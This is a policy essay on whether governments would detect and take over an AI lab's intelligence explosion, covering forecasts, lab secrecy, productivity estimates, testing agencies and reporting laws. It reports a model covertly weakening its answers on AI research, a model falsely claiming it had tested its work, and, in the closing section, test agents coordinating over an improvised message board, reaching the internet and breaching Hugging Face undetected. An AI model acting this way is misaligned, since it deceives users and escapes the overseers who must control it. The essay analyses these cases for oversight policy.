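# Whether governments would notice and take over an AI lab's intelligence explosion

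## The question and Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea in 1965, arguing that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all such work would design even better machines. The idea has since become a political question, because the companies that develop the most capable AI models (the "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) now use those models in their own research. If one of them set off an intelligence explosion, would its government notice, and would officials take control before it ended?

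The best-known prediction that a government would notice and take over an AI lab's intelligence explosion comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. In June 2024 he predicted that the United States would absorb the leading labs into a national-security programme, which he calls The Project. He hedges this prediction more than its reputation suggests, and he assumes several of its premises without much argument.

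### What would happen inside the lab

Aschenbrenner explains the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that contains his forecast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive job a person can.) AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, code experiments, interpret the results and start again, all on a computer. If a model can do this job, the lab can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

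His estimate for 2027 starts from tens of millions of chips, which at 2024 prices would generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. He assumes a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match somewhat under 200 million people. After setting half the chips aside for experiments, he settles on roughly 100 million human equivalents, compared with a few hundred researchers at a leading lab in 2024.

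Aschenbrenner guesses that research would go ten times faster, rather than hundreds of thousands of times, because all the AI copies would need the same limited chips for their experiments. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, so ten years of progress in one would mean a factor of 100,000. He thinks this would take AI from the level of a good human researcher to superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best people in nearly every field) in about a year. He also describes a slower scenario in which research runs 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026/27, three times faster a year later, and ten times faster only in 2028/29.

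According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, Aschenbrenner told his investors in November 2026 that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that 2027 could bring about three years of progress. He has a large financial stake in this forecast, but the commentator Zvi (2026) also wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, though they might not.

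An intelligence explosion might at first have little effect on anyone outside the company. Aschenbrenner says people may still be getting their hair cut as usual while AI research takes off. That is why it matters whether a government knows. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force decisions much faster than human institutions can normally make them. If the process takes a year, a government that hears of it six months in has lost half its time to respond. By the end of that year, if Aschenbrenner is right, the company's chief executive might have the means to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff's cooperation because AI would be doing most of their jobs.

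### Takeover and restriction

People who argue about "nationalising" AI often confuse takeover with restriction. A takeover is any arrangement in which the state directs a lab's development work, whether through ownership, a contract or a merged programme. A restriction is an order to stop, delay or limit a model, and it leaves the company in charge of development.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner in June 2024, they took opposite sides of this distinction. Patel would accept a rule that labs must talk to the president's national security adviser before starting the next big training run. Aschenbrenner responded by citing Skunk Works, the division of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin that builds secret aircraft. Patel's rule would be a restriction, and even many such rules would not fulfil Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project.

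### The forecast

In *IV. The Project*, Situational Awareness forecasts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026/27, and that people in the Pentagon and Congress will begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2027/28, The Project is under way in this forecast, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster being built at record speed. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028/29, and superintelligence exists by 2030. As of December 2026, the change in mood is due, but The Project could still start on schedule.

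Aschenbrenner expects the mood to change gradually, as each year's models outdo the last and a consensus spreads from leading scientists to executives and officials. Along the way, he expects a first truly frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. He thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs will play a major part, because every member of Congress would then have an opinion.

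One of his own footnotes poses a problem for the second of these. In the chapter on the intelligence explosion, Situational Awareness notes that AI research may be easier to automate than biology. If so, the explosion could come before any biological scare had alerted the US government.

Aschenbrenner's prediction of spying has a better claim to have come true than his prediction of a government project. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who counts Chinese espionage against AI companies among the predictions that have come true. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026, reportedly a Saudi national, and that the FBI made an arrest. This is far short of the wholesale Chinese infiltration that Aschenbrenner had in mind. The same week's news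 included the first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, which commissioned a report on AI risk and asked for a way to report incidents. Commissioning a report is still a long way from The Project.

Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which cloud companies, labs and government form a joint venture. He doesn't expect soldiers to seize the labs, and the project probably wouldn't involve literal nationalisation. The labs would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), as they "voluntarily" made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the people in charge, since in the 1940s Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the atomic bomb. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 essay on his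 record, calls this plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. He would dispute the word "nationalisation", but it is still a takeover if the state directs the work.

### Two precedents: March 2020 and the uranium committee

Aschenbrenner's confidence comes largely from Covid. In late February 2020 he was sure that the epidemic would overwhelm the hospitals, but almost nobody seemed to care, and the mayor of New York was still telling people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had completely failed to foresee this reaction, and he is determined not to make the same mistake about AI.

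His other precedent, the atomic bomb, reflects less well on governments. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that such a weapon might be possible. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments would lead to the first reactor, waited months for $6,000 in research funding (about $135,000 in today's money, by Aschenbrenner's figures). Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began in December.

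These delays seem a bigger problem for the forecast than Aschenbrenner acknowledges. The full effort began more than two years after Einstein's letter and about nine months after the British conclusion. An intelligence explosion of the length he expects would be over, or nearly over, within either interval. The uranium committee's delay was tolerable because physics research wasn't becoming ten times faster in the meantime.

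Covid is the more encouraging precedent on speed, but the comparison is weak in another way because the epidemic was public. Hospitals filled, other countries published their death counts, and officials didn't have to rely on a company's account. An intelligence explosion inside a lab could stay secret for much longer. Both precedents are also cases in which the government eventually acted on a large scale, and many more alarms have led to nothing.

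Patel objected that the only part of the government's 2020 Covid response that worked was Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, and that private companies led it. Aschenbrenner pointed to the government's large advance commitments to buy vaccines, and said that The Project would probably look like Warp Speed too. But promising to buy a company's product is not the same as directing its research. If The Project follows that model, it might amount to much less than a takeover.

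### How late is late?

None of this would much surprise Aschenbrenner, who expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He told Patel he expected nationalisation to come, as with Covid, when "it's kind of too late". In *V. Parting Thoughts*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he warns that no "crack team" is coming to handle things, and reckons that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understand what is about to happen.

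Aschenbrenner's dates put the start of The Project about a year before the explosion, but his text doesn't commit him to that order. He writes that the question is "not if but when", and that officials may realise what is happening a couple of years before the explosion or in the middle of it. He would much prefer that they realise early, because a crash programme to secure the labs needs those years. If the government steps in only at the very end, he argues, China will already have stolen the secrets and the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model).

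This concession matters more than Aschenbrenner seems to think. A state that notices the intelligence explosion only halfway through has, in practice, missed much of what it was supposed to control, yet the forecast would still count as correct. He is also less certain than the word "inevitable" suggests. In the closing chapter, he calls the whole story the single most likely scenario for the decade and says he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

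### Will happen and should happen

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, but he spends most of the chapter arguing that it should.

Of his reasons for a government project, Aschenbrenner raises security most often. He argues that a private company can't withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built for classified material and physical protection of the data centres, and a lab needs the state for much of this. He also wants a proper chain of command, because he sees superintelligence as a weapon and democracies put weapons under elected governments. He says the labs' own arrangements collapsed at their first test, when the OpenAI board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Finally, he doubts that competing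 start-ups would ever slow down for safety. During the intelligence explosion, someone may have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run by three months while China catches up, and he thinks ordinary regulation is far too slow for that.

Patel objected that if superintelligence would let a chief executive carry out a coup, it would let a president do so too. He also said that merging rival research teams might slow everyone down, and asked why, since nationalisation is hard to reverse, the government shouldn't wait for evidence that the explosion would be that fast. Aschenbrenner replied by pointing to the 200-year record of American checks and balances, though he admitted that he wasn't confident a government project would be competent.

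These are good questions about whether The Project is desirable, but they bear on the forecast only through Aschenbrenner's rather quick inference that if the country needs The Project, officials will see the need and act on it. Patel offered some support for this inference. Policy people in Washington had told him that nationalising anything is very hard and that the law constrains what the government can take, but when he asked about superintelligence in particular, they conceded that it probably would be nationalised. However, his question assumed that superintelligence existed. In the real case, officials would first have to be convinced that it did, or was about to.

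### Does the forecast feed itself?

Some critics argue that predicting The Project can't be separated from recommending it, because telling Washington that it is inevitable helps bring it about. They draw on securitisation theory, a school of thought in international relations which holds that security threats are partly created by how people talk about them. Someone with standing declares that something threatens the nation's survival, and if the audience accepts this, measures that would normally be out of the question become acceptable. The danger may be real, but the response still depends on how it is framed. On this view, presenting it as a threat to the United States from China leads to secrecy and a race, while presenting it as a threat to humanity from AI leaves room for a pause or a joint international project.

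Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, made a related complaint without the theory. Leaders who believe that a contest is existential and will be decided in the next few years can justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and shutting out foreign researchers. Kannegieter thought the stakes were false because the language models of 2024 could not reason and made things up. Most of those technical objections are now out of date. This weakens the complaint somewhat, because drastic steps are easier to justify when the danger is real, but the point about framing still holds.

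Aschenbrenner's text contains a partial answer. He would say that competition between great powers, not his essay, will draw the state in, and that the softer options don't work. He dismisses calls for an indefinite pause in one sentence of the closing chapter, but he gave Patel a fuller argument. Arms control held in the 1980s, he said, because a country that cheated gained little. Near an intelligence explosion, a three-month lead might be decisive, so each side would have an enormous incentive to break the agreement. He would offer China a deal once America and its allies were clearly ahead.

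That is an argument that racing is hard to avoid. It doesn't show that his own forecast has no effect, and other things he says suggest that it does. He told Patel that he probably wouldn't be talking about any of this if the labs were secure, because he wouldn't want to wake up the Chinese government, which implies that talk can change what a state does. His favourite precedent also suggests this, since Szilard predicted the bomb and then drafted the letter that got the American government started. If the critics are right, The Project becomes more likely as more officials read Aschenbrenner. That would be bad news for anyone who dreads it, but it gives little reason to think The Project won't happen.

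### Six links

For a government takeover to come in time, six conditions must hold. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had held, the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent.

1. **Signs exist.** Aschenbrenner assumes this. He expects trend lines, revenues and shocking new models to make the situation plain, although by his own account the explosion begins in AI research, where outsiders see least.
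2. **The signs reach officials.** He assumes this too, and says little about how. Consensus simply spreads from the labs to the government. Whether it does depends on what companies disclose and on what government testing institutes get to examine.
3. **Officials believe them.** Here he does argue, from Covid and the bomb. Patel wondered why a 60-year-old bureaucrat would see anything more than a better office assistant, and Kannegieter thought that in 2024 officials would have been right to doubt.
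4. **They have the power to act.** For Aschenbrenner this is close to self-evident: "of course the Feds would step in". Patel's contacts in Washington saw serious legal obstacles, at least until the word superintelligence came up.
5. **They act in time.** Aschenbrenner shares his critics' doubts on this one, and his history of the uranium committee is some of the best evidence for them.
6. **The control is real.** He calls the competence of The Project perhaps the most important open question, and says that scarcely anyone has worked on it. A contract can put the state's name on a programme while the lab's own people, or by then its AI systems, make every decision that counts.

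## Whether a lab's acceleration would show from outside

Labs reveal a lot without being legally required to, including the trend lines and new models that Aschenbrenner counts on. They release products, build data centres, raise money and announce results, and their staff talk. But all of these signs also have ordinary explanations. The most informative fact would be how much AI is speeding up the lab's own research, and even people who study that closely disagree about it.

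### Product releases

If research sped up and a lab kept to its usual release schedule, each new model would improve on the last by more than before. Staff would see the models improve steadily, while customers would see the gains only when a new model came out.

A public chart has already shown AI progress accelerating, though probably not because of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability, and found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A new training method seems enough to explain the acceleration. An official who saw a similar acceleration in the first months of an intelligence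 explosion would have to rule out the same kind of explanation.

A lab might also hold its best models back. Anthropic's researchers were using a model called Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The public got a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, at least ten weeks after the lab's staff did. If research were going ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects, those ten weeks would contain about two years of ordinary progress.

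Anthropic also deliberately made Fable 5 worse at helping to build frontier language models, the work that matters most here. When the model detected such a request, for instance to design the systems that train them, it gave a weakened answer and didn't tell the user. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), was that recent models could accelerate their own development. The company estimated that the limits would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers were furious, and within a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

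Anthropic kept the restrictions but made them visible. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the refusals altogether. The hidden restrictions were much worse for anyone trying to spot an intelligence explosion, because an outside tester could have measured the weakened answers and concluded that the model was poor at AI research. With the notice, testers at least know that they are not seeing what Anthropic's own researchers see.

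### Staff, buildings and money

A lab might stop hiring junior researchers during an explosion, but companies cut hiring for many reasons. Employees would have something extraordinary to talk about, yet their remarks might not sound very different from what some already say. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, quotes one employee who hadn't written any code for about five months and another who felt on good days that "nothing I do matters". The same piece said that AI could not yet build its own successor.

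Data centres are the hardest thing to hide, since satellites photograph them and they need enormous amounts of power. However, most of the construction would come before the explosion, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated AI researchers. An outsider could in principle estimate how much computing power a lab has left after serving its customers, but labs mostly keep private the figures on usage and on the computing power each answer takes. A large remainder might also just be ordinary training. Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

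A lab's fundraising and spending reveal more about the scale of its ambitions than about what is happening inside it. A crude extrapolation from past training costs suggests that an intelligence explosion would cost roughly $10 billion to $100 billion, though the uncertainty is huge. Investors would want to know what they were paying for. A lab that kept raising such sums while losing interest in its user numbers would look suspicious, but labs need money for more chips anyway. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, when it had a product that everyone could try. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public (*AI #172* reported OpenAI's filing). Going public forces a company to reveal more about its spending, but spending on chips doesn't show what they were used for.

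### Could a lab keep it secret?

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that outsiders might not notice an intelligence explosion. They work at or with Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The paper is about internal deployment, a lab's use of its own AI systems for its own work. AI researchers provide a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a lab that automates their work moves ahead of its rivals, and its lead then helps it move further ahead. Its best model may then be worth more used inside the company than sold, especially if selling it would help competitors. Stix and colleagues therefore expect labs to release less, and think some of the most capable systems might never be released. A company could gain enough power this way to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

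Labs have other motives for secrecy, but only some are reasons to hide an intelligence explosion from the government. A lab that fears Chinese spies or wants its rivals to relax has reason to hide it from them, but could still brief the White House. A lab that fears a shutdown or nationalisation has reason to hide it from its own government, especially if its chief executive believes Aschenbrenner's forecast that officials will take over once they notice. A project staffed largely by AI would also be easier to hide, because far fewer people would need to know about it.

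People have been announcing dramatic AI breakthroughs for years, so if an employee posted that research had suddenly taken off, the public might dismiss it as another such claim. The row over Fable 5 is a small example. Anthropic partly justified its restrictions by citing the danger of accelerating AI development. According to Goldman, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, responded that the policy strengthened the view of AI safety as "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If the explosion took only a few months, there might not be time to persuade sceptics.

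A fully secret intelligence explosion seems somewhat unlikely but plausible. The usual objections are that a lab needs customers, capital and staff, and that foreign intelligence services would find out anyway. But a lab could sell older models to pay its bills, and it would need fewer recruits as AI took over more of the work. Secrecy would be harder if the lab needed customers to use its newest model in order to improve it, which it might. Foreign spies may well find out about an explosion, but Washington wouldn't necessarily know just because Beijing did. Competition seems a more serious obstacle to secrecy. If rival labs can offer something nearly as good for less, a secret lead is worth less, and investors have less reason to fund one.

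In 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public but described it publicly. In April it published the model's *System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's abilities and risks, which reported a "striking leap" in test scores. In June Anthropic added that Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted partners that defend critical software.

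Labs have also been fairly open about self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to take the subject to lawmakers, and that OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers didn't share information about it. Outside the industry, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, called Anthropic's June piece arguably the most important development in a month when the government had also restricted the company's newest models.

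All this is evidence that labs aren't secretive by nature, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do during an intelligence explosion. News of a powerful model impresses recruits and investors and gives rivals little they can use, but a method that made training ten times cheaper would be worth keeping quiet because rivals could copy it. The pressure to impress recruits would also fade as AI replaced them.

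### Would the lab itself know?

Even a lab that wanted to tell the government everything might not know how much AI was speeding up its work. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for the model, published in April, included a survey in which staff estimated a productivity gain of about four times.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that he didn't believe the 4x claim, at least on its most natural reading. He asked how much faster all of a company's staff would have to work without any AI to match the company's productivity with it. For Anthropic he guessed about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and he thought employees who had considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced that the figure was 4, his median forecast for when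 coding would be automated would fall from four years away to about 1.3.

In June Anthropic published results from a March poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, with good reason, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier experiment by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

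Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on opinions by estimating the increase in research output from the amount of code written. Not all of his colleagues agree with him. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa used a standard economic formula in which research output equals C^β × N^(1−β), where C is code, N is all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research. Assuming that AI helps less with the most important code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settled on about 2.5. But if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which is roughly what METR's experiment suggested, the result falls to about 2.

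These figures describe how much faster researchers work. AI progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips. Greenblatt's rough formula for research progress is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and he attributes a third of overall AI progress to larger training runs. On these assumptions, AI would be improving about 75 per cent faster if the staff's fourfold estimate is right, and about 18 per cent faster if his own estimate of 1.55 is. Both estimates are for the same lab in the same spring, but only the higher one sounds like the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

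Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the company concluded that this hadn't happened. By then, its automated tests could no longer rule out a dramatic acceleration by themselves. The company relied partly on internal measures that it doesn't publish and partly on the steady trend in its models' capabilities. It also cited mistakes by Mythos 5 that a competent researcher wouldn't make, such as reporting that it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it hadn't.

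People also disagree about where the threshold should be. In April Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it was seeing. Greenblatt thought a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. Kwa noticed a separate problem with the threshold, which counts only acceleration due to AI and leaves out the effect of extra chips. If a lab's computing power grew eightfold in two years while its researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be going about five times faster by the time the lab reached its own threshold.

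Much depends on whether AI can learn to choose the right experiments. The evidence on that is mixed, so two honest people at the same company could give an official opposite answers about whether the explosion had begun. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

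### Perplexity as a public yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits to AI development and use perplexity as the shared measure, a number that everyone could watch (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

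Regular measurements of the perplexity of a lab's best internal model might show progress speeding up long before customers saw anything, since labs can calculate perplexity for models they haven't released. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

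Perplexity has weaknesses as an alarm, though. A lab could improve its score by training a model on text like that in the test, without making the model more capable in general. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because it can make a model much better at solving tasks without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity might therefore have missed a good part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Only the lab can run its internal-only models, so an outsider would still have to get access and check the numbers.

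## What government testers and reporting rules reveal

Government testers are the outsiders best placed to run a lab's unreleased models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Neither can force a lab to hand over a model, so both rely on agreements with the labs, and these mainly cover models being prepared for release.

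### How the testers got access

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and that year leading labs promised to let governments test their next models. The labs were slow to keep this promise. Politico reported in April 2024 that most still hadn't let the institute test models before release.

In August 2024 the US unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and its UK counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the results after the models were released.

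CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), this was a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first, and the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives the most detail on how the testing works in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified premises.

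By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, so a model doesn't have to be public for CAISI to test it. But NIST's announcement doesn't distinguish between unreleased models that are a few weeks from launch and those that a lab means to keep for itself.

It also sets no minimum period for testing before release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August that might settle this, but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

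British access to new models became less secure in the autumn, and it now depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the labs'. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers, the second model in a month that it hadn't submitted, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). An American official said that US review came first for "every new frontier model that comes out". The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

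On 1 December, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. A test like this would probably detect a jump in hacking ability from an intelligence explosion, but only if the testers had the new model.

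### Did the White House silence CAISI?

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The report seems to be right. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called on the administration to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried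 by ABC News. The halt may not have been total, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June.

Officials can still learn what CAISI finds during a halt on publishing. The halt mostly hurts Congress, allied governments and outside researchers, who might otherwise spot something the White House had missed or preferred to ignore. By November the White House had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That raised worries about the unit's independence, though it could get an alarming result to the president's advisers sooner.

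CAISI's size may be a bigger problem. UK AISI has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in November the unit still had no permanent leader. (By then its official name was CAISSI, because President Trump had ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence".)

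### Why a test before release can come too late

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview at least ten weeks before the public got a model of its class. Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. Under that rule, testers could still have started only about 25 days after the lab's own researchers. If research moved at the tenfold pace Aschenbrenner describes, the lab would have made about eight months of ordinary progress in that time.

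That example assumes the lab releases the model, but a lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion might use one model to build a second and the second to build a third without releasing any of them. Government testers would have a correct report on the last public model while the lab's researchers worked with a model two generations ahead. The lab would not have broken an agreement to test models before release.

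Testing one internal-only model would help, but it wouldn't show how quickly the lab had reached that level of capability, since a very capable model might be the product of years of steady work. To notice an acceleration, officials would need to test several internal models in succession or see the lab's own records of how quickly its research was going. Labs could volunteer all of this, but if they didn't, officials would have to rely on reporting laws.

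### What the law requires labs to report

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs to the federal government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The remaining rules come from the European Union and a few states. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice that fills in its details, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, as they stood in January 2026.

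| | When it covers internal use | What the developer reports, and to whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably when a company puts a system into service in the EU for its own use | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office; a detailed model report only when a model goes on the market | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
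| California SB 53 | Explicitly, but some duties start only with "extensive" use, which the law leaves undefined | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, to an office in the Department of Financial Services, where developers must also register | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

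The EU's AI Act appears broad, but it exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover a lab that uses AI to speed up commercial model development, but no court has ruled on the question, and a lab would have a strong incentive to argue that it does. An American company might also keep its automated researchers in California and argue that it had put nothing into service in Europe.

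California and New York come closest to requiring the information an official would need. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. However, regulators don't receive the test results behind the summary and have no independent way to check it. A lab that sincerely believed its research was accelerating safely might also have little to report.

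Kwon and Casper worry mainly about timing. They describe a system that a lab assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with more training and new tools. By March the system could be far more capable, but the lab might have judged each change too small to disclose. Both states let the company decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. The European code has a similar weakness.

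Reports made to a state also have to reach the federal government. California's officials may pass on what they learn, but the emergency-management office that receives a quarterly risk summary would first have to recognise that it was urgent.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff who work on critical safety risks raise concerns anonymously, and it protects those who do. New York has no equivalent. Whistleblowers may be the best hope of catching a lab that misleads its regulators, but SB 53 doesn't protect every engineer who might notice that research had accelerated sharply.

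A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask. This objection seems weaker for an intelligence explosion than for AI in general, because only a handful of companies could plausibly start one. Officials would have more trouble knowing which of a lab's many internal models to request, and when.

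### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was an unplanned test of how quickly a lab and its government would notice a dramatic event.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue.

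The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR and Redwood Research later identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents started in OpenAI's own test environment, but the company's monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test.

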